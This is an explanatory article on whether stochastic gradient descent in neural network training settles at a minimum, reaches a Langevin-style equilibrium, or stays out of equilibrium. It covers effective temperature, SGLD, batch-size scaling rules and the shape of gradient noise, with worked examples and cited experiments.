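# Gradient descent and Langevin dynamics: does neural network training reach a minimum or an equilibrium?

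## What it would mean for training to reach equilibrium

Almost all neural networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a network's parameters in many small, partly random steps that tend to reduce its errors. Langevin dynamics, a model from physics, describes a process that looks similar, in which a particle slides downhill in an energy landscape while molecules knock it about. Given enough time, the particle reaches thermal equilibrium, and a short formula gives the probability of finding it at any position. Theories of neural network training often assume that SGD either reaches the same kind of equilibrium or comes to rest at a minimum of the error.

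A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which together form one long vector θ. For a given input, such as a photograph, the weights determine the output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. The loss L(θ) measures how wrong the outputs are, averaged over N training examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ),

where ℓᵢ(θ) is the error on example i. One can picture L as the height of a landscape and θ as a position in it, though the landscape has as many horizontal directions as the network has weights, often billions.

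Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. The gradient ∇L points in the direction of steepest ascent, so each step goes the opposite way:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ).

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If η is very small, the steps closely follow a smooth curve, the gradient flow dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), with each step covering η units of time. Along this curve the loss changes at the rate −|∇L|², so it never rises, and the motion stops only where the gradient is zero.

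The full gradient is expensive, because every step needs a pass through every example. SGD makes do with a mini-batch, a random draw of B examples, perhaps 256 out of a million:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηgₖ,

where gₖ is the average gradient on the mini-batch. Over many draws gₖ averages out to ∇L(θₖ), but any single draw misses it by a random amount. One pass through the whole data set is an epoch, and training often takes several, as Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in their review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*.

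### The Langevin equation and the Boltzmann distribution

The Langevin equation adds random kicks to gradient flow:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(2T) dW.

The first term moves the weights downhill on the loss. The second adds noise through dW: over a short time dt, each weight receives a Gaussian kick with mean zero and variance dt, independent of the kicks to other weights. The temperature T sets the strength of the kicks, and at T = 0 only gradient flow remains. Each kick is also independent of earlier ones, and the kicks are equally strong in every direction and at every point in the landscape. In SGD, the sampling error of the mini-batch replaces the kicks, with an effective temperature that grows with η/B.

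One run of this equation gives one jagged path. To get at probabilities, imagine a huge number of copies of the run, each with its own kicks, and let p(θ, t) be the density of copies near θ at time t. Copies neither appear nor disappear, so the density at a place can change only because copies flow in or out:

∂p/∂t = −∇·J, with J = −p∇L − T∇p.

This is the Fokker–Planck equation. J is the probability current, the net flow of copies past each point. Its first term describes the downhill slide, and its second describes diffusion, in which random kicks tend to carry copies from crowded places to sparse ones.

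Now try the Boltzmann distribution, p(θ) = e^(−L(θ)/T)/Z, where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Differentiating gives ∇p = −(1/T) p∇L, so the diffusion part of the current is −T∇p = +p∇L, and therefore

J = −p∇L + p∇L = 0.

At equilibrium, downhill drift and diffusion cancel at every point, so the distribution stops changing. For a one-dimensional bowl, L = ½hθ², the equilibrium distribution is a Gaussian centered on θ = 0 with variance T/h, where T is the temperature. The average loss is T/2 above its minimum, whatever the curvature h.

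The calculation depends on several conditions that may not hold in training. The constant Z has to be finite, which it isn't if the landscape has a floor that extends forever. The noise has to be the same in all directions and places, but Huang and Deng (2026), in their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, stress that SGD noise varies with both. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) adds that the loss of a neural network is highly degenerate, with many directions in which it hardly changes. The cancellation also doesn't show how long the copies take to reach the Boltzmann distribution from their starting points.

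### Steady without being at equilibrium

A distribution can also stay constant while probability circulates within it. Suppose a particle hops among three sites, A, B and C, arranged clockwise in a ring. From every site it hops clockwise three times a minute on average and anticlockwise once a minute. By symmetry it spends a third of its time at each site, and those fractions never change. Yet it hops from A to B at an average rate of 3 × ⅓ = 1 a minute and from B to A at 1 × ⅓ = ⅓ a minute, so there is a net current of ⅔ of a hop a minute from A to B. The same current flows from B to C and from C to A, and on average the particle completes a net lap every minute and a half.

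Detailed balance rules this out. It requires the traffic between every pair of states to be equal in both directions: p(A) × rate(A→B) = p(B) × rate(B→A). In the ring, it holds only if the clockwise and anticlockwise rates are equal. The physicists Zia and Schmittmann use such a ring in *Probability currents as principal characteristics* to argue that occupation probabilities alone cannot describe a steady state, since the biased and unbiased rings have the same probabilities. Detailed balance can also be tested without knowing the probabilities. It holds if the product of the rates around every closed loop is the same in both directions. Here the products are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and 1, so detailed balance fails.

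The same split appears in the Fokker–Planck equation. A density is stationary when ∇·J = 0, where J is the probability current, meaning that as much probability flows into each place as out of it. The current can then be zero everywhere or it can circulate, two cases that *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2021) contrasts. Physicists reserve the word "equilibrium" for zero current and call the circulating case a non-equilibrium steady state. Machine learning papers often use "equilibrium" for anything that has stopped changing, which has caused a fair amount of confusion.

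### Four ways for training to end

Training can therefore end in four ways, and they differ in what an observer with access to the weights would measure.

| Outcome | Length of the full gradient | Spread of the weights over time | Recording played backwards | Effect of the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest at a minimum | Zero | Zero | Nothing moves | Can decide which minimum |
| Equilibrium | Fluctuates around a positive level | Constant | Statistically the same | None, once the run has explored everything |
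| Non-equilibrium steady state | Fluctuates around a positive level | Constant | Statistically different | None, if there is only one such state |
| No stationarity within the run | No fixed pattern | Still changing | Usually different | Usually persists |

With a constant learning rate η, SGD can stop only at a point where the gradient is zero on every mini-batch. If only the average gradient over all examples is zero, later mini-batches move the weights away again, and holding them still requires shrinking η towards zero.

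At equilibrium the gradient vector averages to zero, because the weights are as often on one side of the valley as on the other, but its average length stays positive. For the Langevin equation, the mean of |∇L|² equals T times the mean of tr H, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the landscape's curvature. A gradient norm that stays positive therefore rules out the weights having come to rest, but doesn't distinguish between the other outcomes. Nor does a gradient norm that shrinks to zero quite prove that the weights have come to rest. Yaida (2018) points out in *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent* that under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the weights can keep growing without limit as the network becomes more confident. The landscape flattens as they grow, so the gradient shrinks even though the weights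 never settle.

It takes a long run to tell whether the spread of the weights has stopped growing. Kunin and colleagues took five convolutional networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and resumed training for ten epochs. The size of the individual steps stayed nearly constant, while the squared distance from the starting weights kept growing as a power of the number of steps. This shows that the weights were not at rest during those ten epochs, but it is weaker evidence against a stationary distribution than it seems. A particle already in a steady state also moves away from its starting position, and the distance levels off only once the particle has had time to cross the whole region it occupies. Kunin and colleagues themselves model the motion as stationary.

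Yaida offers a more direct check on stationarity. If the distribution has stopped changing, the average of |θ|² must be the same before and after a step. Expanding |θ − ηg|² and cancelling gives

⟨θ·∇L⟩ = (η/2)⟨|g|²⟩,

where the brackets mean an average over the stationary distribution. Both sides are easy to measure during training, and the relation needs no assumption about the shape of the noise or the smallness of the steps. It is a necessary condition only. A run can satisfy it without being stationary, and since it holds in every stationary state it cannot separate equilibrium from a state with currents.

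To tell equilibrium from a steady state with circulating currents, an observer has to look at the order of events. At equilibrium, the correlation between one weight now and another weight a hundred steps later stays the same if the two weights are swapped, whereas a circulating current makes the two correlations differ. (With momentum, a variant in which each step carries over part of the last one, the observer must also reverse the velocities, because even a pendulum in thermal equilibrium circulates in the plane of position and velocity.) The observer can also give the system a small push. At equilibrium, the size of its spontaneous fluctuations determines its response, according to the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) applies this test to linear regression without regularisation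 and finds that SGD changes from equilibrium to non-equilibrium behaviour at the interpolation threshold, the model size at which a perfect fit to the training data first becomes possible.

In principle, it is easy to test whether the result depends on the starting point by training twice from different initial weights and comparing long-run averages. There is little reason to expect the averages to agree. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) notes that a training algorithm generally has infinitely many stationary distributions over weights, so two starts need not lead to the same one, although some properties of the function that the network computes may still agree. Yaida describes how this could happen. At a small learning rate η, one would expect a separate pond of probability around each minimum, and the ponds merge as η grows. A run confined to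 one pond may be in local equilibrium, but which pond it occupies still depends on its history, whereas the full Boltzmann distribution does not.

### Why a flat loss curve cannot settle it

In practice people judge convergence by the loss curve, but a flat curve is compatible with all four outcomes. At rest the loss is constant, and in either kind of steady state it fluctuates around a constant mean. The average loss can also level off when no stationary distribution exists. Consider two weights with loss L(x, y) = ½x², a straight valley with a level floor. Under the Langevin equation, x settles into a distribution with variance T, so the average loss levels off at T/2. But y diffuses along the floor with variance 2Tt, which grows without limit, so the two weights together never reach a stationary distribution.

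Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this at scale in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*. They trained ResNet-101, a deep image classifier, on ImageNet. Whenever they held the learning rate constant, the loss levelled off while the gradient norm stayed roughly where it was. Longer training did not change this. In a 300-epoch run at a learning rate of 0.01, they saw no clear progress after about epoch 50, and the gradient norm still did not fall. They also checked for estimation error, since noise inflates a gradient norm computed from too few images. The estimate dropped from 2.68 to 0.70 as the sample grew, but it levelled off there, well above zero. Transformer-XL, a language model trained on Wikipedia text, behaved in the same way. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, a simpler image collection that the network could fit completely, the gradient norm did go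 to zero. Some networks may therefore come to rest. The ImageNet and Wikipedia runs rule this out only in their own cases, and they do not show which of the other three outcomes took place.

The loss curve looks flat partly because of arithmetic. When the changes in loss over n steps are added up, all but the first and last values cancel, so the average decrease per step is (L(θ₀) − L(θₙ))/n. As long as the loss stays bounded, this tends to zero as n grows, whatever the weights are doing. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, without assuming that the landscape is smooth. They note that an average change of zero does not guarantee that the average loss converges, because a bounded quantity can keep drifting up and down ever more slowly. The usual way of plotting the loss also makes it look steadier. In their ImageNet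 runs, averaging the mini-batch losses over an epoch gave a much smoother curve than evaluating the full loss at the end of the epoch.

### What depends on the answer

Whether training reaches equilibrium or a minimum affects which solution it selects. Suppose a one-dimensional loss has two equally deep valleys, one with a quarter of the curvature of the other. At low temperature, the Boltzmann distribution gives the flatter valley twice the probability, and with many weights such factors multiply. A process that comes to rest follows a different rule. In linear regression with more weights than examples, infinitely many settings fit the data perfectly, and as Lavie and colleagues recount, gradient descent from the origin converges to the one with the smallest norm. From any other starting point, it converges to the nearest perfect fit. The Boltzmann formula gives all these fits the same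 value because they have the same loss, and it cannot be normalised because they extend to infinity.

Whether training reaches equilibrium also determines whether its history matters. If it does, the initial weights, the order of the data and the earlier learning rates have no lasting effect, and only the loss and the final temperature matter. Someone who wanted to know what a network would learn could then study the formula e^(−L/T) and ignore the path. A non-equilibrium steady state may also be independent of the path, but the loss and a temperature are no longer enough to determine it. Zia and Schmittmann observe that such states have no general counterpart to the Boltzmann formula, and that small changes to the rules of motion can alter them drastically, so the details of the optimiser matter again. If the run ends before anything becomes stationary, one has to study the path. Local equilibrium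 would require both a formula for the fluctuations within a valley and an account of how the network reached that valley.

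## How mini-batch noise becomes a temperature

Mini-batch noise depends on the data, the network and the current weights. Treating it as a temperature requires a short derivation and quite a few assumptions.

### From sampling error to random kicks

Split the mini-batch gradient into its mean and an error:

gₖ = ∇L(θₖ) + ξₖ.

The error ξₖ averages to zero over the possible batches. Its size depends on how the gradients on single examples scatter around ∇L(θ), which is described by their covariance matrix C(θ). Averaging over B independent examples divides the covariance by B, so ξₖ has covariance C(θₖ)/B. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2017) gives the factor as 1/B − 1/N for a training set of N examples, so the noise disappears when the batch is the whole training set. The 1/N correction is tiny when B is much smaller than N, as it usually is.

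By the central limit theorem, an average of many independent contributions is roughly Gaussian. The SGD step then becomes

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ) + (η/√B) C(θₖ)^(1/2) zₖ,

where zₖ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers and the matrix C^(1/2) gives them the right covariance.

This has the same form as the Euler–Maruyama method, the simplest way to simulate a stochastic differential equation on a computer. The method advances time in small steps. At each one it adds the drift multiplied by the time step, plus a Gaussian kick whose standard deviation is proportional to the square root of the time step. Let each SGD step cover η units of time, as in gradient flow. A standard Brownian kick over that time has standard deviation √η, whereas the SGD kick carries a factor η/√B = √η × √(η/B). The leftover factor √(η/B) therefore belongs to the equation itself:

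dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/B) C(θ)^(1/2) dW.

Suppose now that the noise is equally strong in every direction and everywhere in weight space, so that C = cI, where c is the variance of a single-example gradient along any one direction. Matching the noise term to the √(2T) of the Langevin equation gives

T = ηc/(2B).

Shi, Su and Jordan (2020), in *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators*, reach the same result in the form exp(−2L/s), where s is the learning rate after absorbing the noise variance and batch size, here ηc/B. Many papers drop the constants and simply write T = η/B. (Jastrzębski and colleagues define T as ηc/B but print the exponent as −L/(2T), which does not solve their own equation. In their notation it should be −2L/T.)

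The derivation relies on five assumptions:

1. The steps are small, so the gradient barely changes over one of them.
2. The gradient noise is Gaussian.
3. The batches are independent of one another. Most training code instead shuffles the data and goes through it once per epoch, so an example that has just appeared cannot return until the next epoch.
4. The noise covariance is constant and isotropic, C(θ) = cI.
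5. Training lasts long enough for the distribution to settle.

Small steps, Gaussian noise and independent batches are enough to justify the differential equation. The Boltzmann distribution also needs constant, isotropic noise, so Lavie and colleagues speak of an effective temperature only in special cases. The constant Z in the Boltzmann formula must also be finite, and Shi and colleagues note that weight decay ensures this. Jastrzębski and colleagues, who work through the isotropic case, call its assumptions too restrictive to apply directly to practical training.

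In an ordinary simulation, a smaller time step gives a better approximation to a fixed equation. In the equation for SGD, the step size η also appears in the noise term, so shrinking it at a fixed batch size removes the noise and leaves plain gradient flow. Keeping the noise would require shrinking B along with η, but a batch must contain at least one example. Yaida concludes that SGD does not become a stochastic differential equation in any limit. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping η small but nonzero, so the equation they use to approximate SGD depends on the learning rate.

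### A network with one weight

Take the loss L = ½hθ² with curvature h = 1, a single-example noise variance of c = 32, a batch size of B = 32 and a learning rate of η = 0.1. The mini-batch gradient then has noise variance 32/32 = 1, and the temperature is

T = (0.1 × 32)/(2 × 32) = 0.05.

The Boltzmann distribution is a Gaussian with variance T/h = 0.05, so the weight is typically about 0.22 from the minimum, and the average loss is 0.025.

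SGD itself is also easy to solve exactly in this case. Each step is θₖ₊₁ = 0.9θₖ − 0.1ξₖ, so a stationary variance v must satisfy v = 0.81v + 0.01, which gives v ≈ 0.0526. The continuous equation gives 0.05, which is about 5% too low. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves the temperature at 0.05 but raises the exact variance to 0.0556. Runs with the same η/B therefore have only approximately the same variance, even when the loss is exactly quadratic and the noise is exactly Gaussian. The continuous equation's error grows with ηh.

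The effect of the starting point also fades after about the same number of examples in both runs. With η = 0.1, the average distance from the minimum shrinks by a tenth at each step, so the effect fades substantially in about ten steps of 32 examples, or 320 examples. With η = 0.2, it takes about five steps of 64, which is also 320. Jastrzębski and colleagues argue more generally that training curves with equal η/B should coincide when plotted against epochs. Curvature changes the time required much more. In a direction with h = 0.01, the same temperature gives a variance of 5, and the effect of the starting point takes about a thousand steps to fade at η = 0.1.

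### Constant-rate SGD near a minimum

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, extend this calculation to many weights and drop the requirement of isotropic noise. They assume that the gradient noise is Gaussian, that its covariance C is constant over the region that the weights visit, that a continuous equation approximates the discrete steps, and that the loss in this region is a quadratic bowl ½θᵀHθ with positive curvature in every direction. SGD then becomes an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which a pull proportional to the distance from the minimum competes with constant noise. Counting time in steps, as they do, the process is

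dθ = −ηHθ dt + (η/√B) C^(1/2) dW.

Its stationary distribution is a Gaussian around the minimum. At every step the pull shrinks the covariance Σ by η(HΣ + ΣH), while the noise adds η²C/B. The two balance when

HΣ + ΣH = (η/B) C.

With a single weight this gives ηc/(2Bh) = T/h again, and with isotropic noise it gives Σ = TH⁻¹, the covariance of the Boltzmann distribution. If C equaled the Hessian H, the solution would instead be Σ = (η/2B)I, and the weights would spread equally in all directions even if the valley were a thousand times steeper in one direction than in another. A Gaussian stationary distribution is therefore no evidence for the Boltzmann formula, and the noise in real networks is far from isotropic, as the next section explains.

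Mandt and colleagues tested the covariance equation on a linear regression that predicts wine quality, and the measured spread of the weights closely matched the equation's prediction. That problem has a single bowl-shaped minimum, so it suits their assumptions. For other models, they expect the theory to apply only late in training, because the assumptions often fail during the initial search. The weights then move fairly directly towards a nearby minimum, and SGD begins to sample from the stationary distribution only once the average gradient has become small. In a network with many minima, SGD would then reach at most a local equilibrium.

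They also show that with momentum, where each step keeps a fraction 1 − μ of the previous one, the ratio η/B in the covariance equation becomes η/(μB). The cloud grows but keeps its shape. At the common momentum setting of 0.9, μ is 0.1 and the effective temperature is ten times higher than without momentum.

### Langevin noise added on purpose

In 2011 Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh added Langevin kicks to SGD. Their algorithm, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), draws samples from a distribution chosen in advance. Usually this is a Bayesian posterior, which gives every setting of the weights a probability based on prior plausibility and on how well it explains the data. If the loss is the average negative log-probability per example, with the prior included, the posterior is proportional to exp(−NL). That is a Boltzmann distribution at temperature 1/N. The SGLD update is

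θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηgₖ + √(2ηT) zₖ, with T = 1/N.

The added noise has variance 2ηT in each direction, and the mini-batch noise still contributes about η²c/B. As η falls, the mini-batch contribution shrinks faster and becomes negligible by comparison. Its shape then no longer matters, so SGLD can eventually reach the right distribution even if the mini-batch noise is not isotropic or Gaussian.

At a constant learning rate some of the mini-batch noise remains, and with isotropic noise the actual temperature is T + ηc/(2B). Mandt and colleagues conclude that constant-rate SGLD generally overestimates the posterior's spread. In the one-weight example with a thousand training examples, the target temperature is 0.001, but at η = 0.1 the mini-batches add 0.05, fifty times the target. Reducing the excess to 5% of the target requires η = 0.0001, and the starting point then influences the weight for about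 ten thousand steps instead of ten. Mandt and colleagues list this slowness among the method's drawbacks.

Shi and colleagues compared gradient descent, SGD and SGLD on a two-weight quadratic bowl, averaging over a thousand runs. Plotted against time t = kη, where k is the number of steps and η is the learning rate, the error curves of gradient descent and SGLD hardly changed with the learning rate. SGD's final error dropped whenever they lowered the learning rate. In SGLD the experimenter chooses the temperature separately, while in SGD the learning rate sets both the speed and the temperature.

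Researchers who need true Boltzmann samples from a network still add the noise themselves. *Statistical mechanics of transfer learning in fully-connected networks in the proportional limit* (2024) does this to test a theory about the Boltzmann distribution, training one-hidden-layer networks at η = 0.001 and a fixed temperature of 0.01.

### Evidence that the ratio matters

Even so, there is good evidence that η/B is a useful control for ordinary SGD. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained VGG11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.001 and B = 128, then with both values five times larger, and the training curves nearly coincided. They also compared oscillating the learning rate between 0.001 and 0.005 at a fixed batch size with oscillating the batch size between 128 and 640 at a fixed learning rate, and the curves were again similar. When they increased the batch size from 50 to a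 much larger value in VGG11 and a ResNet, raising the learning rate by the same factor reproduced the original curve better than raising it by the square root of that factor.

The ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, also affected where training ended. The experiments used four-layer networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. Networks trained with a higher η/B tended to end at flatter points, where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was smaller, and to be more accurate on held-out images. Settings with equal ratios gave similar accuracy. We would expect these results if noise steers SGD towards flat regions, but they are correlations across runs. The networks also used batch normalisation, which makes curvature depend on the overall size of the weights.

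Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024), in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, measured the fluctuations themselves. They used a restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer model that learns the distribution of its data, small enough that the correct eigenvalues of WᵀW were known, where W is the weight matrix. Some of these eigenvalues were equal pairs. Random fluctuations make eigenvalues repel each other, so SGD could never learn such a pair exactly, and the remaining gap measures the noise. They varied η from 0.01 to 0.1 and B from 4 to 64 independently, training 7,500 machines for each combination. The gap grew as √(η/B), as expected if the variance is proportional to temperature. A follow-up, *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning* (2024), reports empirical support for this account in a very small GPT-style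 language model.

If only η/B matters, then doubling the batch size should have the same effect as halving the learning rate. Over 2B examples, two steps at learning rate η/2 and batch size B move the weights downhill by about η∇L, with total noise variance 2 × (η/2)² × c/B = η²c/(2B). One step at learning rate η and batch size 2B moves them equally far with the same noise variance. *Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for SGD on linear regression with noisy data. It compares a schedule that doubles B after each phase with one that halves η, using the same number of examples per phase in both. The two final errors, measured above the best achievable error, are within a constant factor of each other. The proof covers a finite number of steps and doesn't require equilibrium at any stage.

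### Yaida's relations as a test

Two runs with matching training curves behave alike, but both could still be far from stationary. Yaida's relation ⟨θ·∇L⟩ = (η/2)⟨|g|²⟩ tests whether a run is stationary, and it is exact for the discrete process. In the one-weight example, the left side is 0.0526 and the right side is 0.05 × (1 + 0.0526) = 0.0526. The 1 in the bracket comes from the noise, and the 0.0526 comes from the squared full gradient. The stochastic differential equation leaves out the second term, so it gives 0.05.

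Yaida trained a small fully connected network on MNIST's handwritten digits and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Both used weight decay to stop the weights from growing without limit. After 100 epochs at η = 0.1, the running averages of the two sides had converged. They converged again, more slowly, when training continued at lower learning rates. The MNIST network ran for 500 epochs at each rate down to 0.01, then for 1,000 epochs each at 0.005 and 0.003. Passing the test doesn't prove that the runs were stationary.

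A second relation tests the quadratic bowl. If the average loss is also constant from step to step, then to leading order in η

⟨|∇L|²⟩ ≈ (η/2)⟨tr(H C̃)⟩,

where C̃ is the average of ggᵀ over mini-batches. With constant curvature and constant noise, the mean squared gradient should be proportional to η at small learning rates. In the digit network it was, up to about η = 0.01. In the CIFAR-10 network it visibly departed from proportionality even at around 0.001. That network passed the test for stationarity, yet the quadratic loss or the constant noise assumed by Mandt and colleagues, or both, failed at all but very small learning rates.

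Yaida also used the first relation to set the learning rate, lowering it by 10% whenever its two sides agreed to within 1%. Accuracy was comparable to that of a schedule fixed in advance.

### The critical batch size

η and B can be increased together at a fixed ratio only up to a limit, because the steps also get larger. Sclocchi and Wyart (2023), in *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, calculate this limit for a perceptron, a simple classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of a weighted sum. Another perceptron, the teacher, supplies the correct labels, so only one direction in weight space carries useful information. Training uses the hinge loss, which is zero for an example once the perceptron classifies it correctly by a margin κ, and stops when the loss is zero on all P examples.

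With small batches and a large enough learning rate, noise increases the weights along the irrelevant directions until they settle at a size proportional to η/B. The useful weight must become larger than these before the perceptron can fit the hardest examples. It reaches about (η/B)P^γ, where the exponent γ depends on how many examples lie close to the boundary between the classes. In this regime, runs with different batch sizes but the same η/B follow the same path. When η/B is below a threshold proportional to κ, the noise no longer affects the result, and SGD behaves like gradient descent.

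Large batches also change the outcome through the first step, which alone moves the useful weight by a distance of order η. When B is larger than a critical batch size of order P^γ, this distance exceeds (η/B)P^γ, and the perceptron overshoots the noise-driven path instead of following it. Above this batch size, η alone determines the final weights.

Sclocchi and Wyart found the same regimes in a fully connected network classifying digits as odd or even and in a convolutional network distinguishing animals from other objects. For the digits, the critical batch size grew as about P^0.2 with a small margin and P^0.4 with a large one, so ten times as much data raised it by a factor of 1.6 or 2.5. The effect of η and B on performance was less uniform. In the convolutional network with a large margin, stopping training early removed most of it.

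*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) finds a similar limit for language models, where the best learning rate grows in proportion to B only while B is far below the gradient noise scale, roughly the batch size at which signal and noise in the gradient are equally large. Past that point, the best learning rate starts to fall. But the proportional rule is for SGD, and as *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) points out, people usually train language models with Adam. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. When noise dominates, that size falls as 1/√B, which makes the steps larger by √B, so the ratio to hold constant is η/√B.

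Meterez and colleagues tested this version on language models of 150 to 600 million parameters. Wherever a standard schedule would have halved the learning rate, theirs divided it by √2 and doubled the batch size. The final losses were nearly identical (2.856 against 2.859 for the 300-million-parameter model at a starting batch size of 256), and their schedule took about 36% fewer steps. Well above the critical batch size, neither this schedule nor one that only enlarged the batch matched the standard one, and the gap widened as batches grew. At those batch sizes there is little noise left to remove, and only a lower learning rate can stop the steps from overshooting the minimum.

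*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a model on 10.4 billion tokens at batch sizes from 256,000 to 2 million tokens and found that the best learning rate grew with batch size B as B^0.558. Doubling the batch size therefore multiplied the best learning rate by 1.47, compared with 1.41 under the square-root rule and 2 under the linear rule. A single exponent may hide differences within the network. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) shows that, in a quadratic model with noise, directions with different ratios of curvature to noise can favour different rules.

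### A temperature without equilibrium

Sclocchi and Wyart warn that their temperature η/B is not a thermodynamic quantity, because training generally ends before reaching thermal equilibrium. In their perceptron, for example, the irrelevant weights hover around a steady size during training, but the useful weight keeps growing as a power of time. Once every example has zero loss, the weights stop changing. The ratio η/B determines where they stop, even though the distribution over weights was never stationary.

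The linear scaling rule is weak evidence for equilibrium because it also follows from weaker assumptions. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) derives it without using a temperature. A mini-batch loss averages over its examples, so each example in a batch of B has only 1/B of the influence it would have alone. Multiplying the learning rate by B restores that influence.

Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, trained small networks to imitate other networks and found that the loss and gradient at the end of training rose sharply when η/B reached about 1. Their diagram has a temperature axis, but they kept the batch size at 4 throughout, so the experiment shows the effect of the learning rate alone and does not test the ratio. They describe the networks as non-equilibrium systems during training and use "temperature" to mean the strength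 of the fluctuations.

A physical temperature would also have to pass the fluctuation–dissipation test. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) applied this test to six ordinary SGD settings that might serve as a temperature control, and all six failed. To control the formation and break-up of circuits in small transformers with a temperature, Dong had to add isotropic Gaussian noise to the weights, scaled by √(2ηT) as in SGLD.

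## The shape of the noise and the distribution it produces

Linear regression shows why mini-batch noise varies with direction and with the parameters θ, whereas a single temperature would require isotropic, constant noise. Suppose a model predicts xᵀθ for an input x with target y, and its loss on that example is ½r², where r = xᵀθ − y is the error. The gradient is r x. It is parallel to x, so the noise is strong in directions along which the inputs have large components, and there is none in a direction along which every input's component is zero. The gradient is also proportional to the error, so doubling every error quadruples the noise covariance C(θ).

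### Why the noise follows the curvature

The inputs also determine the curvature of the loss. The Hessian H is the average of xxᵀ over the training examples. At the minimum the average gradient is zero, so C is the average of r²xxᵀ. If the size of the error is unrelated to the input, the two factors average separately:

C ≈ ⟨r²⟩H = 2L·H.

In a neural network, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights takes the place of x. The Hessian also gains a term containing r and the second derivatives of the output, but this term is small near a good fit. There, the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, and it fades as the loss goes to zero.

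Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, ℓ = −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Here the link to curvature comes from an identity:

∇²ℓ = ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ − (∇²p)/p.

If we draw the labels from the network's predictions instead of the data, the last term averages to the second derivative of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always one, so the averaged term is zero, and the average of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ, known as the Fisher information matrix, equals the average Hessian. But SGD uses the labels in the data. Averaging ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ over those gives the empirical Fisher matrix, which matches C near a minimum but is guaranteed to match H only if each label occurs as often as the network predicts.

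A network that fits its training data closely doesn't meet this condition. If a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the squared gradient with respect to the raw score that it turns into a probability is 0.01² = 0.0001. The curvature with respect to that score is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, or 99 times larger. If the network were equally confident about every example, C would still be proportional to H, but much smaller than H. But for an example on which it gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, the squared gradient and the curvature are both 0.25. The ratio of noise to curvature can therefore differ nearly a hundredfold between directions that depend mostly on confident examples and directions that depend mostly on uncertain ones.

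The proportionality holds fairly well in practice. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, review earlier measurements that found a close match in a convolutional image classifier and a reasonable one in a transformer. Other researchers found the two matrices to be proportional, but not equal, in several image classifiers. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, also use the approximation but call it "somewhat crude".

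In *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models*, Ding, Quan and Tu (2026) trained an image generator on CIFAR-10 and computed exact Hessians for subsets of about a thousand weights. Across the whole network, noise variance rose roughly in proportion to curvature. Within each type of layer, it rose more slowly, so the proportionality may partly reflect differences between layers.

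The curvature of trained networks is very uneven, so the noise is too. Huang and Deng describe a typical Hessian spectrum as a few large eigenvalues and a broad mass near zero. In *The alignment property of SGD noise*, Wu, Wang and Su connect this unevenness to SGD's tendency to find flat minima. For overparameterised models with square loss, they prove that a global minimum can be stable under SGD only if its Hessian satisfies a bound.

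### A separate temperature for each direction

The covariance equation HΣ + ΣH = (η/B)C is easy to solve when C and H share their eigenvectors. If the curvature along eigenvector i is hᵢ and the single-example noise variance is cᵢ, the variance of the weights in that direction is

σᵢ² = ηcᵢ/(2Bhᵢ).

The variance in each direction is Tᵢ/hᵢ, which is the one-weight result T/h with a separate temperature Tᵢ = ηcᵢ/(2B) for each direction. When cᵢ = ahᵢ, the curvature cancels and every direction has the same variance, ηa/(2B), as in the earlier example with C = H.

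If two directions have curvatures 10 and 0.1, the Boltzmann distribution of the loss has a hundred times the variance in the flat direction as in the steep one, at any T, and the same excess loss in both. Noise proportional to curvature instead produces the same variance in both, so the steep direction has a hundred times the excess loss of the flat one. Liu and colleagues solve the discrete process exactly and find this equal variance at small learning rates, with some extra variance in the steep directions at larger ones.

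Even so, downhill drift and diffusion cancel along each eigenvector, so detailed balance holds and the state is an equilibrium. Its distribution is proportional to exp(−Φ), with

Φ(θ) = Σᵢ hᵢθᵢ²/(2Tᵢ).

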